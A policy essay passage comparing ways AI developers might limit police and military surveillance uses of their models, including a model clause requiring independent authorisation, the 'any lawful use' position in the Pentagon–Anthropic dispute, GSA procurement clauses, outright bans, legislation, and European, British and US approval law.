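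None of these authors asks AI developers to require, as a term of sale, that every government get independent approval for each intrusive use. That exact position appears to have no prominent advocate, so there is no standard wording to examine.

### A model clause

A developer that wanted the full condition could write something like this:

> 1. The customer must not use the model to identify, locate, track or profile people, or to search their devices or private communications, for policing or intelligence purposes, unless an independent body has approved that use in advance. This includes analysis of data that the customer already holds.
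> 2. Paragraph 1 does not cover statistics that single out nobody, work on evidence in a case already before a court, or searches that the person concerned has agreed to.
> 3. An independent body is a court, commissioner or commission that can refuse the request, and that neither the customer nor its minister can instruct, overrule or dismiss.
> 4. The approval must be in writing. It must state the purpose, the data, the period and the people or group concerned, and show that the body knew an AI model would do the analysis.
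> 5. If delay would endanger life, a senior officer may approve the use, and the customer must apply to an independent body within 24 hours. If the body refuses, or has not approved the use within 72 hours, the customer must stop and delete the results.
> 6. The customer must log every covered use and send the developer the name of the approving body and the date and reference number of the approval. Each year, an auditor acceptable to both sides must compare the log with the approvals.
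> 7. If there is credible evidence of unapproved use, the developer may suspend covered uses, except in emergencies under paragraph 5, and must inform the body that oversees the customer. After a deliberate or repeated breach, the developer may end the contract.

The clause does not cover battlefield use, because courts do not normally approve the identification of enemy soldiers. An army that profiles civilians for intelligence purposes would still need approval. The developer receives a reference number but not the case file, so it knows that an approval exists but not who the suspect is. The right to suspend follows the State Department's advice, and the audits and reports to an oversight body follow Kaye's. The deadlines are arbitrary, and a developer could reasonably choose others.

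Force A may have to go back to court, because an order that covers only the collection of phone data would not satisfy paragraph 4. If the judge then approves the profiling, the developer has to allow it. Kaye would reject that result, because under his standard a judge may authorise surveillance only of a specific person, and the law should permit it only for the most serious crimes. A developer could add that standard to the clause, but would then be overruling Force A's judge, and the condition would lose much of its advantage over a ban.

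Under the clause, Forces B and C can't go ahead as they are, even though Force B has a named officer who is accountable for the decision. Both may still use the model to translate documents, draft reports or prepare evidence for a trial.

### Urgent cases and missing laws

The emergency rule would cover a search for a gunman who fired on the protest and is still at large. But Force B's country may have no court that can hear the application afterwards. The force would then have to stop after 72 hours and delete its results, even if it were a day away from finding him. A developer could avoid this by letting a force continue while the threat to life lasts, provided it searches only for the suspect.

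The emergency rule doesn't cover urgent work where no life is at risk, such as stopping a fraud suspect who is about to move money abroad. The police could still use their older methods, but they wanted the model because those methods are slow. How much the clause hinders them depends mainly on how quickly the courts act. The delay may be an hour if a duty judge answers the phone at night, but the clause would rule out most urgent investigations in places where applications take weeks. Extending the emergency rule to any imminent loss of evidence would help, but officers can describe a great many investigations that way.

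Police in Force C's country could also object that they didn't write its laws, and that crime victims there would suffer for the legislature's omission. Under the Guiding Principles, a company has the same responsibility wherever it operates, so a gap in local law does not lower the standard. Without the clause, the risk falls on the marchers, who didn't write the law either. But under the Principles a company should also consider the harm that ending a relationship would do, including crimes left unsolved. That harm is a stronger objection to refusing all sales to police than to a clause that leaves most office work unaffected.

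Force B has the stronger complaint if its chief is willing to go before a judge but no judge has the power to hear the request. The developer could agree in advance to accept approval from a panel of retired judges, as long as the force binds itself to obey the panel's refusals and the minister can't dismiss its members. Oakland's ordinance suggests that a city can create outside control without waiting for national legislation, although the control Kaye describes there covers purchases, not individual searches. The panel could not punish an officer who lied to it, and a government could pick compliant members, but it would still be a better check than the chief's own signature.

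## The case for selling for any lawful use

People who think developers should sell for any lawful use object that voters chose neither the panel of retired judges nor the company that insisted on it, even though the panel might be a good check on Force B's chief. In their view, legislatures decide what police and armies may do, courts enforce the limits, and politicians who misuse their powers can lose office. A developer that adds its own limits makes public policy for people who cannot vote it out. They see the same problem with an authorisation condition, even though it leaves each decision to a judge, because a company that demands a judge's order where parliament has given the decision to a police chief has changed who decides.

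The best-known supporters of this view are American and mostly discuss war. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to President Trump, filed a brief supporting the government in one of Anthropic's lawsuits. Its chief legal officer, quoted in O'Neill (2026), *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, said that in national defence "operational control can't rest with a private permission structure". Her colleague Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, wanted "those most accountable to the American people", not profit-seeking corporations, to set the terms of war.

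Parts of the argument also appeal to people who don't support selling for any lawful use. Wittes, who supported Anthropic's lawsuit, would leave the analysis of lawfully held data to the government. The British parliamentary committee that wanted ministers to keep signing warrants also thought it mattered who is accountable for the outcome.

The argument about voters also applies fairly well to police forces. A mayor or minister answers for most of them, and Americans elect many of their sheriffs. However, courts already approve many individual police searches but not air strikes, so requiring a judge's order would interfere less with police work than with a military campaign.

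### Planning around a supplier

Armies and police forces also need tools they can count on. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, a senior administration official complained that Anthropic's two prohibitions left a considerable grey area, and that it was unworkable to negotiate individual uses with the company or have Claude unexpectedly block some of them. Under Secretary Michael similarly complained about having to telephone Anthropic for an exception.

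The department can't easily settle such doubts by inspecting the product. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that government lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them as it would hardware. It therefore has to trust the supplier. AFPI's brief adds that a vendor that can withhold, alter or attach conditions to access creates a risk even if the vendor intends no sabotage.

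The officials' main example is weak. According to the official who spoke to Axios, an Anthropic executive asked someone at Palantir, a software company, whether the US had used Claude in its raid to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The official took the question to imply disapproval. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the department, or with its partners beyond routine technical matters. Even by the official's account, the question came after the raid and nothing stopped working. Anthropic also could not shut down its models on the department's classified networks, as the court later found.

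The worry is more reasonable for a service in the developer's own cloud, where safety software can block a request at any moment. It is also a stronger objection to vague terms than to clear ones, because planners can allow for a ban with clear limits but can't predict how the vendor will interpret a vague one each time.

An authorisation condition does fairly well on this test, since the agency knows before it starts that it needs an order. It doesn't know whether or when a judge will grant it, but any force that already needs warrants plans for that uncertainty. The developer's right to suspend access after a breach is a problem, because a force accused of searching without approval could lose the tool halfway through an unrelated investigation, based on the company's reading of the evidence.

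### Why OpenAI accepted the wording

When OpenAI announced its agreement with the Department of War, it gave reasons that only partly overlap with AFPI's. It said the US military needs strong AI models because potential adversaries are adopting them. It also said it wanted to calm the dispute between the department and the AI companies, and that it had asked the department to offer every AI lab the same terms.

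OpenAI also expected its technical limits to hold whatever the contract allowed. This is hard to reconcile with AFPI's position, because if OpenAI's software blocks a lawful request in the middle of an operation, OpenAI has exercised a private veto even though its contract permits all lawful purposes. So OpenAI's signing the contract is poor evidence that it accepts the argument for deference.

### From a memorandum to contract wording

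Secretary Hegseth made this view purchasing policy in his AI strategy memorandum of 9 January (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and gave it 180 days to add "any lawful use" wording to AI contracts. That deadline passed on 8 July.

Hegseth's reasons were mainly about speed and had little to do with voters or courts. He wanted soldiers to have the newest models within 30 days of public release, and told officials that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". He also set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive "non-statutory requirements". Many of the limits on military AI, including the directive on autonomous weapons, are the department's own rules and not acts of Congress. If officials can waive those rules, "any lawful use"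 may come to mean any use that a statute or the Constitution doesn't forbid.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, went further in a draft contract clause on 6 March 2026. A week earlier the president had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) contained three provisions that would have made most developers' limits worthless:

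- The contractor would grant the government an irrevocable licence, for the duration of the contract, to use the system "for any lawful Government purpose".
- The system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's "discretionary policies".
- Where the clause conflicted with a vendor's own terms, the clause would win.

An authorisation condition would have failed on all three counts. If no statute required a judge's approval, the developer's demand for it would have been a discretionary policy, which the clause would have overridden. The draft let the two sides revise the licence in individual orders, so an agency could have agreed to the condition. Police might have been among the buyers, because the draft defined "Government" by reference to a statute that also lets state and local governments buy some technology through GSA.

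Contractors' lawyers objected. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) called the draft a surprise and said GSA had released it outside the usual rulemaking process, with a very short comment period. Congress also hadn't voted on the rule that vendors must defer to the law, which is awkward for a policy whose defenders appeal to democratic procedure.

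Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause* pointed out that the draft left "discretionary policies" undefined, and that developers build many safeguards into a model during training, which makes them hard to separate out. GSA had partly anticipated this by adding that nobody would have to retrain a model or alter its weights. A vendor could therefore have had to switch off a filter that screens requests, but could have kept a refusal the model had learned. The same protest search might then have failed on one company's model and worked on another's under identical contract terms.

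GSA published a new draft on 17 June that dropped both the "any lawful Government purpose" licence and the ban on refusals (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). The new licence covered only the purposes and scope of work in each contract or order. It was still irrevocable, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). Industry had pushed back substantially before the change, according to Crowell &amp; Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The redraft is therefore better evidence of vendors' bargaining power than of GSA changing its mind about whether vendors should defer to the government.

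The clause is now in force, though not yet as a formal regulation. GSA issued it in late September as a "class deviation", a departure from its purchasing rules that lasts until GSA withdraws it or completes a rulemaking. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, gives 19 October as the effective date and says contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts. She describes the changes since the June draft and doesn't mention the broad licence returning. The government can now suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed a performance problem.

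The final clause still takes precedence over conflicting vendor policies and terms of service, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Its effect on a developer's limits probably depends on each order. A ban on profiling protesters doesn't conflict with an order for a tool that summarises invoices, but if the order describes profiling protesters, the agency can argue that the ban has no effect. A developer that wanted an authorisation condition would be wise to get it into the order, because the clause might override a rule that appears only in the developer's usage policy.

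GSA has kept buying from Anthropic, which refused the Pentagon's wording. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, reports that federal agencies can now get 40% off Claude usage, with no minimum purchase.

### Declining the contract and policing it

The claim that vendors should defer to the government has a weak version and a strong one. In the weak version, a vendor may turn down a government contract, but if it signs one, it may not police how the government uses the product. In the strong version, a vendor may not turn down the contract at all.

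Thayer states the weak version when he says that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business". He objects only to a company that becomes embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Four months earlier, O'Neill leaned towards the strong version, arguing that a company which sells into defence and markets itself as indispensable cannot then claim to decide when the country may use its technology. On her argument, a company can still stay out of defence, but one that already supplies it would find it hard to justify leaving.

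President Trump promised never to let a company "DICTATE HOW OUR GREAT MILITARY FIGHTS AND WINS WARS", in a post quoted by Tom's Hardware. On its own, that promise fits the weak version, as does his order to stop using Claude. The government went further by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, which threatened the company's business with every defence contractor. According to The Daily Beast, a judge remarked that the department "could just stop using Claude". She has since ruled against the designation, but Michael insisted afterwards that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

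The appeal to voters and courts supports only the weak version. A company that declines to sell does not take away any public power, and the police can buy elsewhere or build their own tool. A legislature that wants to compel suppliers can pass a law, as Congress did in 1950 with the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise some defence orders. An official who punishes a refusal without such authority is governing without a mandate, which is the same objection made against companies that refuse.

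The planning argument also supports only the weak version, since a supplier that refuses at the outset takes nobody by surprise. The strong version has to rest on need. If an army must have the best model within 30 days, every refusal by a leading developer weakens the army. This argument had some force in early 2026. The official who spoke to Axios admitted that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because rival companies were "just behind" in specialised government work. By May, seven companies had signed agreements for classified networks, which weakened the case for compelling any one of them.

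The weak version also has an odd result, because a developer that objects only to protest profiling should refuse the whole contract, and the fraud unit then loses its document review as well. It is also not obvious why a limit that both sides agreed to before signing should count as a veto, since the agency has consented to it and can buy from someone else if it doesn't like the terms. Thayer's complaint is strongest against a vendor that decides for itself which government uses to allow, as Anthropic and OpenAI both do. It is weaker against a clause that leaves the decision to a judge, although the company would still decide when to suspend access for a breach.

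### When "lawful" means that nobody has legislated

Critics reply that a use may be lawful only because no law yet forbids it. Force C needs no approval to profile ten thousand marchers, but the legislature may never have considered a tool that could do so. Some US surveillance law has similar gaps. In such cases, a developer that defers to the law defers to the agency's own lawyers, who decide day to day what the law allows.

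Defenders of selling for any lawful use can answer that legislatures should fill gaps in the law. Some gaps exist because legislators considered a restriction and rejected it. A company that dislikes the result can publish its evidence and lobby for a statute like anyone else. If each vendor filled the gaps in its own way, a person's rights would depend on which vendor the police had chosen.

British history gives this answer some support. In 2015 ministers could approve interception warrants on their own. The next year Parliament passed the Investigatory Powers Act, which added a judicial commissioner's approval, and no vendor had to insist on it. But the reform followed Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about surveillance programmes that the public had known little about. Voters can't demand a law against something they have never heard of, and agencies often keep their use of AI secret. The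 marchers would also gain little from a statute passed three years after the police identified them.

The answer also assumes that the legislature is accountable to voters. Where it isn't, "any lawful use" means whatever the rulers permit, and the argument from democratic mandate gives a developer no reason to defer to them.

Among democracies, the defenders have a better case for Force B than for Force C. Force B's legislature gave the decision to the chief, so a developer that demands a judge's order overrides a choice made by elected legislators. Legislators in Force C's country may have made no such choice, in which case the developer would override only the force's own view of what it may do.

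## Three other answers: fixed prohibitions, no sales to police, and legislation

Supporters of an authorisation condition and supporters of any lawful use both accept that a police force may sometimes profile ten thousand marchers, but they disagree about whose permission the force needs. Some people think developers should ban such uses outright, whoever permits them. Others think developers should not sell to the police at all. A third group wants legislatures to write the rules, so that neither the company nor the agency decides.

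### Why Anthropic prefers bans

Anthropic's chief executive gives different reasons for the company's two fixed prohibitions. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argues that today's best AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. He accepts that such weapons may later be critical to national defence, and says the department has not taken up Anthropic's offer to help make them more reliable. This ban could therefore end once the models are reliable enough.

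Amodei's argument against mass surveillance applies even if the models are reliable. US agencies can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and a capable model can combine them into a picture of anyone's life. Amodei says this is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. Better models make the problem worse, so the ban on this use has no obvious end. In a January 2026 essay, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he called domestic mass surveillance with AI entirely illegitimate but accepted the use of the same tools against autocratic adversaries.

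The Pentagon replied that its guidelines already prohibited both uses, according to BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans*. If so, it would have lost little by putting the same limits in the contract. But the Pentagon can rewrite its guidelines alone, and a contract would have given the supplier a say in any change to the limits. The Internet Governance Project reports that the Pentagon refused when Anthropic asked for wording against the bulk collection of Americans' publicly available information.

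Amodei's statements do not discuss letting a judge approve exceptions, but his reasons suggest why he might resist it. A judge may find that the police have good grounds for a warrant even if the model they plan to use is unreliable. With mass surveillance, most of the people watched are under no suspicion, so a judge who allowed it would be approving a general policy more than a search of particular people.

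A ban also requires less involvement by the developer in the customer's work. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic's exceptions concern "high-level usage areas" and leave operational decisions to the military. An authorisation condition would require the developer to know enough about each operation to confirm that someone had approved it.

On classified networks, a developer might never find out about a breach. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* argues that under an "all lawful uses" standard, secrecy would probably stop Anthropic from mentioning anything illegal the department did, let alone challenging it in court. Secrecy would hide a breach of a fixed prohibition just as well, and the post concedes in a footnote that the department could agree to the limits and then ignore them. So although a fixed prohibition is simpler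 to write than an authorisation condition, it may be no easier to enforce on secret work.

### The trouble with "mass surveillance"

Wittes, who thought Anthropic's red lines needed refinement, pointed out that "mass surveillance" is not a term in US surveillance law. Some mass surveillance is plainly legal. The Pentagon may film everyone who walks up to its doors and compare their faces with images of known terrorists, and he knows of no law against filming traffic from aircraft. A military planner may need a large dataset showing where Americans live in an area the US is about to bomb. A ban covering all of this would stop the military from using surveillance to guard a building or to avoid bombing its own citizens.

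He also wondered whether the weapons ban applied to anything. The US military does not currently use fully autonomous weapons, he wrote, and they might not pass a legal review if it tried to use them. He asked whether Anthropic would object to Claude running defences against drones and missiles. Such defences target machines, but the falling debris regularly kills people.

Better drafting can answer much of this. U.S. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill, the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, avoids the word "mass". It would stop the Department of Defense from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States "without an individualized, articulable legal basis", wherever the data came from. The department would need a legal basis for each person, so the number of people affected would not matter. Unlike Wittes' own version, this wording covers the analysis of data the government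 already holds.

Read literally, the wording might forbid the Pentagon's door cameras, since the guards have no individual reason to check most visitors. It also does not specify who decides whether a legal basis exists, so the department's own lawyers could. If a developer borrowed the wording, added an exception for guarding buildings and required a judge to confirm the legal basis, it would have something close to an authorisation condition.

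The bill keeps one fixed prohibition. The department could never use AI "solely" to monitor activities that the First Amendment protects, including peaceful protest. If a similar rule bound the police, Force A could not profile marchers merely for marching, even with a judge's order. But "solely" leaves a gap, because a force could say it was also looking for whoever broke the shop windows.

Even a well-drafted ban can be wrong in a particular case. Suppose someone plants a bomb at the protest and escapes, and the police want to identify everyone who stood near the bomb. A fixed prohibition on identifying people at protests would block the search even if a judge had approved it and the bomber might strike again. Supporters of bans can reply that police would stretch any emergency exception, and that detectives can still study the footage themselves. That is a fair defence of a ban on profiling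 marchers' opinions and contacts, because such profiling would rarely help to find a bomber, but it is a weaker defence of a ban on identifying anyone at all.

### The case against selling to police

Campaigners mostly want to ban particular technologies or cut off particular agencies:

- Amnesty International's Ban the Scan campaign wants a ban on facial recognition for mass surveillance, including its sale.
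- The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, wants governments to stop using face recognition.
- Mijente, a Latino advocacy group, wants technology companies to end their contracts with the US immigration enforcement agency, ICE.
- The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a community group in Los Angeles, wants to abolish police surveillance and does not accept better rules as a substitute.

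A developer that refused all sales to police would be extending these groups' arguments to a general-purpose model.

One argument is that a warrant makes an unacceptable tool look respectable. Once a judge has signed Force A's order, its chief can tell critics that a court approved the profiling. Ozer (2025) argues more broadly that US privacy law has relied since the 1970s on "weak procedural safeguards" that accommodated government surveillance. On this view, asking who approved a search distracts from whether the police should have such power.

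Warrants may still constrain agencies. In The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026), the journalist Jason Koebler says agencies use surveillance contractors as "a way to sidestep warrant requirements". They would have little reason to do this if warrants had no effect. Koebler's observation is better evidence for closing this loophole than for refusing to sell.

Campaigners also argue that police tools gain new uses once they are installed. In *Matthew Guariglia’s Techdirt Profile*, a collection of his articles, the EFF policy analyst gives the example of Flock Safety, a US company that sells licence plate readers and gunshot-detecting microphones to police. In October 2025, EFF warned that Flock was preparing to use the microphones to detect human distress, which its advertising first described as "screaming". The advertising also offered detection of "community disruption",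 including fireworks. Guariglia concludes that companies and police justify a tool by pointing to the worst crimes, then add new uses without necessarily asking the public.

In July 2026, Flock dropped distress detection after what it called "community consultation". The episode supports the worry that uses spread, but it also shows that public pressure can stop one use while the rest of the product stays on sale. A general-purpose model can be put to new uses more easily than a microphone. A police force that buys one for translation can ask it to profile marchers the same day, without new equipment or an advertisement that EFF might notice.

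The last argument is that errors fall on particular groups. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that many facial recognition algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. The best algorithms have improved since, but the Internet Governance Project notes that police who relied too heavily on such matches have arrested the wrong people several times. Guariglia adds that gunshot detection in Chicago led police to shoot at children who were lighting fireworks. These are errors in matching faces and sounds, so they don't show how often a language model misreads fraud files or whose files it misreads.

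Refusing every sale to police would also stop useful work, such as reviewing documents in fraud cases. Police must look for material that helps the defence as well as the prosecution, so faster review could help innocent suspects too. Campaigners can rightly answer that police investigated fraud before these models existed, but without them victims and defendants would wait longer. Most of the campaigns' demands could be met without stopping this work, since a developer could refuse to support facial recognition and still sell software for reading invoices.

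Refusing to sell makes more sense when the developer objects to a particular agency's main work. Wittes noted that his proposed rule would probably not stop ICE from using Claude to find migrants. His solution was for Anthropic not to do business with ICE, and according to press reports he cited in March 2026, Anthropic had no contracts with the agency. Refusing to sell to a specific agency is easy to apply because the developer only has to check who the customer is.

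### Let the legislature decide

People who think developers should allow any lawful use also say legislatures should set the limits. Those who make legislation their main answer add that the current limits are inadequate and that legislators should change them soon.

Amodei is one of them, even though he runs a company that sets limits of its own. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, worries that AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to "either governments or companies". He wants checks on both. His proposals for the state include:

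- closing the "data broker loophole", which lets agencies buy Americans' data for bulk analysis
- banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, ideally by police as well as the military
- making autonomous weapons answer to court orders and legislation, possibly by giving judges or a legal review panel an "off switch"
- giving anyone who faces adverse government action access to AI at least as capable as the government's

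Civil liberties groups also want Congress to act. In June, Guariglia told a House subcommittee that governments must not adopt powerful technologies without strong and clear safeguards for constitutional rights (*Statement of Matthew Guariglia*, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Civil Society Groups Urge Congress to Close Surveillance Loopholes Supercharged by AI* describes letters from a coalition that includes the Brennan Center for Justice and the Center for Democracy & Technology. The coalition warned that without new law, AI would make privacy violations "harder to detect, easier to scale".

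Unlike a developer's contract, a statute would bind every supplier, so a company with strict terms would not lose the sale to a laxer rival. It would also bind an agency that builds its own tool or downloads an open-weight model.

### The bills of 2026

Senate Democrats introduced most of the year's bills on military AI, and several bills appeared shortly before the committee that oversees the armed forces drafted its annual defence policy bill. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares six of them. The table covers the bills most relevant to surveillance.

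| Bill | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin) | Bar the Pentagon from using AI to monitor people in the US without an individual legal basis | Introduced in March; the Senate's defence bill includes similar prohibitions |
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act (Coons and Reed) | Bar mass surveillance of people in the US with military AI | Introduced on 8 June; the Senate's defence bill largely follows it |
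| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand) | Create an oversight system for military AI | Introduced on 2 June and sent to committee |
| Annual defence bill for 2027 | In the Senate version, prohibit some domestic surveillance with AI | The House passed its version in July; the Senate committee approved a different one in June |
| Annual intelligence bill for 2027 | Require more transparency about intelligence agencies' use of AI | Approved in committee |
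| SAFE Act (Lee and Durbin) | Renew a foreign surveillance power with more privacy protections | Introduced early in the year |

The defence bill has the best chance of becoming law, because Congress passes one every year. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the Senate text as less specific about domestic surveillance than other Democratic proposals. Just Security considers the text's prohibitions stronger than Slotkin's because they allow no waiver. Both assessments can be right, because Slotkin's waiver applied only to autonomous weapons and removing it does not strengthen the limits on surveillance.

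Congress had not finished the bill by mid-November. *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026) reported a dispute over weapons cooperation that had little to do with limits on AI. The two chambers must still agree on one text, and according to Just Security they usually vote on it in December or January. The House version has fewer and looser safeguards on AI, so negotiators could drop the Senate's prohibitions.

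None of the military bills would help the marchers, even if all three forces were American, because the bills restrict the Department of Defense, which does not include city police. Slotkin's text also does not require a judge's approval. Of the proposals described here, Amodei's come closest to covering police, because closing the data broker loophole would limit law enforcement as well as intelligence agencies.

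### Waiting for a law

Legislation is slow and can be weak. The Slotkin bill requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons but does not define "appropriate". One critic told Responsible Statecraft that this loophole would probably make the legislation "meaningless". Another observer thought the bill's exceptions were strict but conceded that a determined department would always find a way around Congress.

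Legislators also get distracted by unrelated disputes. The SAFE Act would renew Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies, and some Americans' messages along with them. EFF opposed renewing Section 702 without major reforms. Congress let it expire on 12 June 2026, after the House rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198, largely because of a dispute about one official. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Bad Few Weeks for Mass Surveillance* (2026), Democrats were refusing to renew it until President Trump replaced his acting intelligence chief.

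Supporters of legislation can reply that developers' terms have loopholes too, and that a company can rewrite them without a vote. But a developer still has to decide what to sell while legislators debate. Amodei's answer is to keep Anthropic's prohibitions while lobbying for laws, but a developer that sold for any lawful use could lobby for the same laws. Calling for legislation therefore doesn't settle what a contract should say this year, though new laws could make the choice less important later. If Force B's legislature required a judge's order for protest searches, an "any lawful use" contract and an authorisation condition would have the same result there.

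The table assumes that Force A's judge has approved the profiling, and that a developer relying on legislation follows existing law until new laws pass. The last column covers a different task to show what a total refusal adds to a ban.

| Developer's answer | Force A profiles the marchers, with a judge's order | Force B does so, with its chief's signature | Force C does so, with no approval | Any of the forces reviews documents for a fraud trial |
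|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any lawful use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Authorisation condition | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Fixed prohibition on profiling protesters | No | No | No | Yes |
| No sales to police | No | No | No | No |
| Legislation | Yes, unless a new law bans it | Yes, until a law requires outside approval | Yes, until a law requires outside approval | Yes |

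## Where the law requires independent approval, and whether approval restrains agencies

Several legislatures already require outside approval, mostly for collecting data. An agency usually needs approval from a judge or commissioner to tap a phone, but once it holds the messages it can often analyse them as it likes. A developer that made independent authorisation a condition of use would therefore repeat the law for some uses and go well beyond it for others.

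### The European Union's rules on faces

The EU's AI Act comes close to requiring authorisation for one kind of tool. It bans police from using live remote biometric identification in public places, with three exceptions that the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls narrow. Police may use it to look for particular victims or missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack, or to search for suspects in listed serious crimes. A member state must pass its own law before its police can use any of these exceptions.

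Each use then needs approval from a judge or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. The European Commission's *Recital 35* explains that police should normally get approval first, and may start without it only when getting it in time is effectively impossible. In that case they must apply within 24 hours, according to the copy of the law in *Article 5 prohibited AI practices*, and must stop at once if the request is rejected.

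The rules are looser for searches of recorded footage. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a force searching recordings for a suspect or a convicted offender has up to 48 hours to ask for approval. The approver may be a judge or an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to court review. The rule on live identification includes the word "independent", but this one does not, so a government might be able to choose a body inside the executive. The force also needs no approval for the first identification of a potential suspect based on "objective and verifiable facts" linked to the offence. Identifying a stranger on camera is a very common reason for such a search, so the exception may cover many routine searches.

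Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) describes this distinction between live and recorded images as important in the Act. It also matters for the protest, because police who search their recordings the next morning fall under the looser rule.

But even under the looser rule, police may never run untargeted searches of recordings, with no link to an offence, a threat or a missing person. If Force A were in the EU, its judge could not lawfully approve matching every marcher's face merely because they marched. A broken shop window would supply a link to an offence, but the European Commission's *Recital 95* says a search must also be limited to particular people, a place and a period. The broken window might therefore justify searching ten minutes of video from outside the shop, but it would hardly justify identifying ten thousand people.

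The ban on live identification has applied since 2 February 2025. The rule on recordings is part of the Act's regime for high-risk systems, which was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing that regime, to December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind. Until the rule applies, searches of recordings depend on national law.

Two large areas fall outside these approval rules. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so an intelligence service could run Force A's search without the approval that a police force needs. The approval rules also apply only to biometrics, so they don't cover text analysis. A model that reads seized messages and phone locations and writes a file on each marcher may count as high-risk under the Act, but it doesn't require the police to ask a judge before using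 the model.

### What the European Court of Human Rights expects of an approver

The European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind 46 countries including the UK, has said much since *Klass* about what an approving body must be able to do.

In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation even though Russian law required a judge's approval for phone taps. Russian judges did not see material about informants or police methods, so they could not test whether the police had reasonable grounds for suspicion. Some approved the interception of every call in the area of a crime. The police also had direct access to the phone networks and did not have to show anyone the judge's order. The court called showing the order to the phone company an important safeguard against abuse, which is the best legal support in Europe for a developer making authorisation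 a condition of use. However, a developer would be taking on this role without the legal mandate that a phone company has.

The European Court of Human Rights does not accept a minister as the approver of secret surveillance. In *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary* (2016), it held that a justice minister was too political to judge whether such surveillance was strictly necessary.

The European Court of Human Rights has been less strict about searches of data that an agency already holds. *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021) concerned bulk interception, in which an agency collects huge volumes of communications and searches them later. The court required a body independent of the executive to approve the operation at the outset, but for search terms tied to an identifiable person it required only prior approval inside the agency. The court has not required independent approval for each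 act of analysis, so a developer that did would be asking for more than European human rights law does.

*Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) is closest to the protest example. A man travelled on the Moscow metro with a cardboard figure of a detained protester. Police identified him from pictures posted online, apparently with facial recognition, and then used the technology to find and arrest him. The court found violations of his privacy and freedom of expression, and considered the use of such intrusive technology against a peaceful protester incompatible with a democratic society governed by the rule of law. A judge's approval would probably not have changed the result, since the man had threatened nobody.

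### Britain

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 requires the double lock, which includes a judicial commissioner's approval, only for what the UK government's *Report on the Operation of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* calls "more intrusive powers", such as interception and "equipment interference" (mostly hacking). Officials in the commissioner's office, IPCO, approve most police requests for communications data, the records of who contacted whom, when and from where.

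Agencies authorise other covert work internally. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) records 7,157 authorisations in 2024 for directed surveillance, such as secretly following someone in public, and no commissioner considered them in advance.

Facial recognition is also outside the double lock. Police forces rely on their common-law powers, data protection law and professional guidance, under which an officer of superintendent rank or above normally approves a live deployment. A British force using this tool is therefore in the position of Force B. In December 2025 the Home Office opened a consultation on a dedicated legal framework. It proposed a single body to oversee police use of facial recognition and similar technology, and asked what safeguards should apply to more intrusive uses. If that body only inspected deployments afterwards, police officers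 would still be the ones approving them.

### The United States

American police generally need a judge's warrant to search a home or phone or listen to calls. Federal and state judges authorised 1,735 wiretaps in 2025, down from 2,297 the year before, according to U.S. Courts. To collect foreign intelligence inside the country, agencies apply to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. Its judges must find probable cause, meaning a reasonable factual basis for believing that the target is a foreign power or its agent and is using the phone or account in question.

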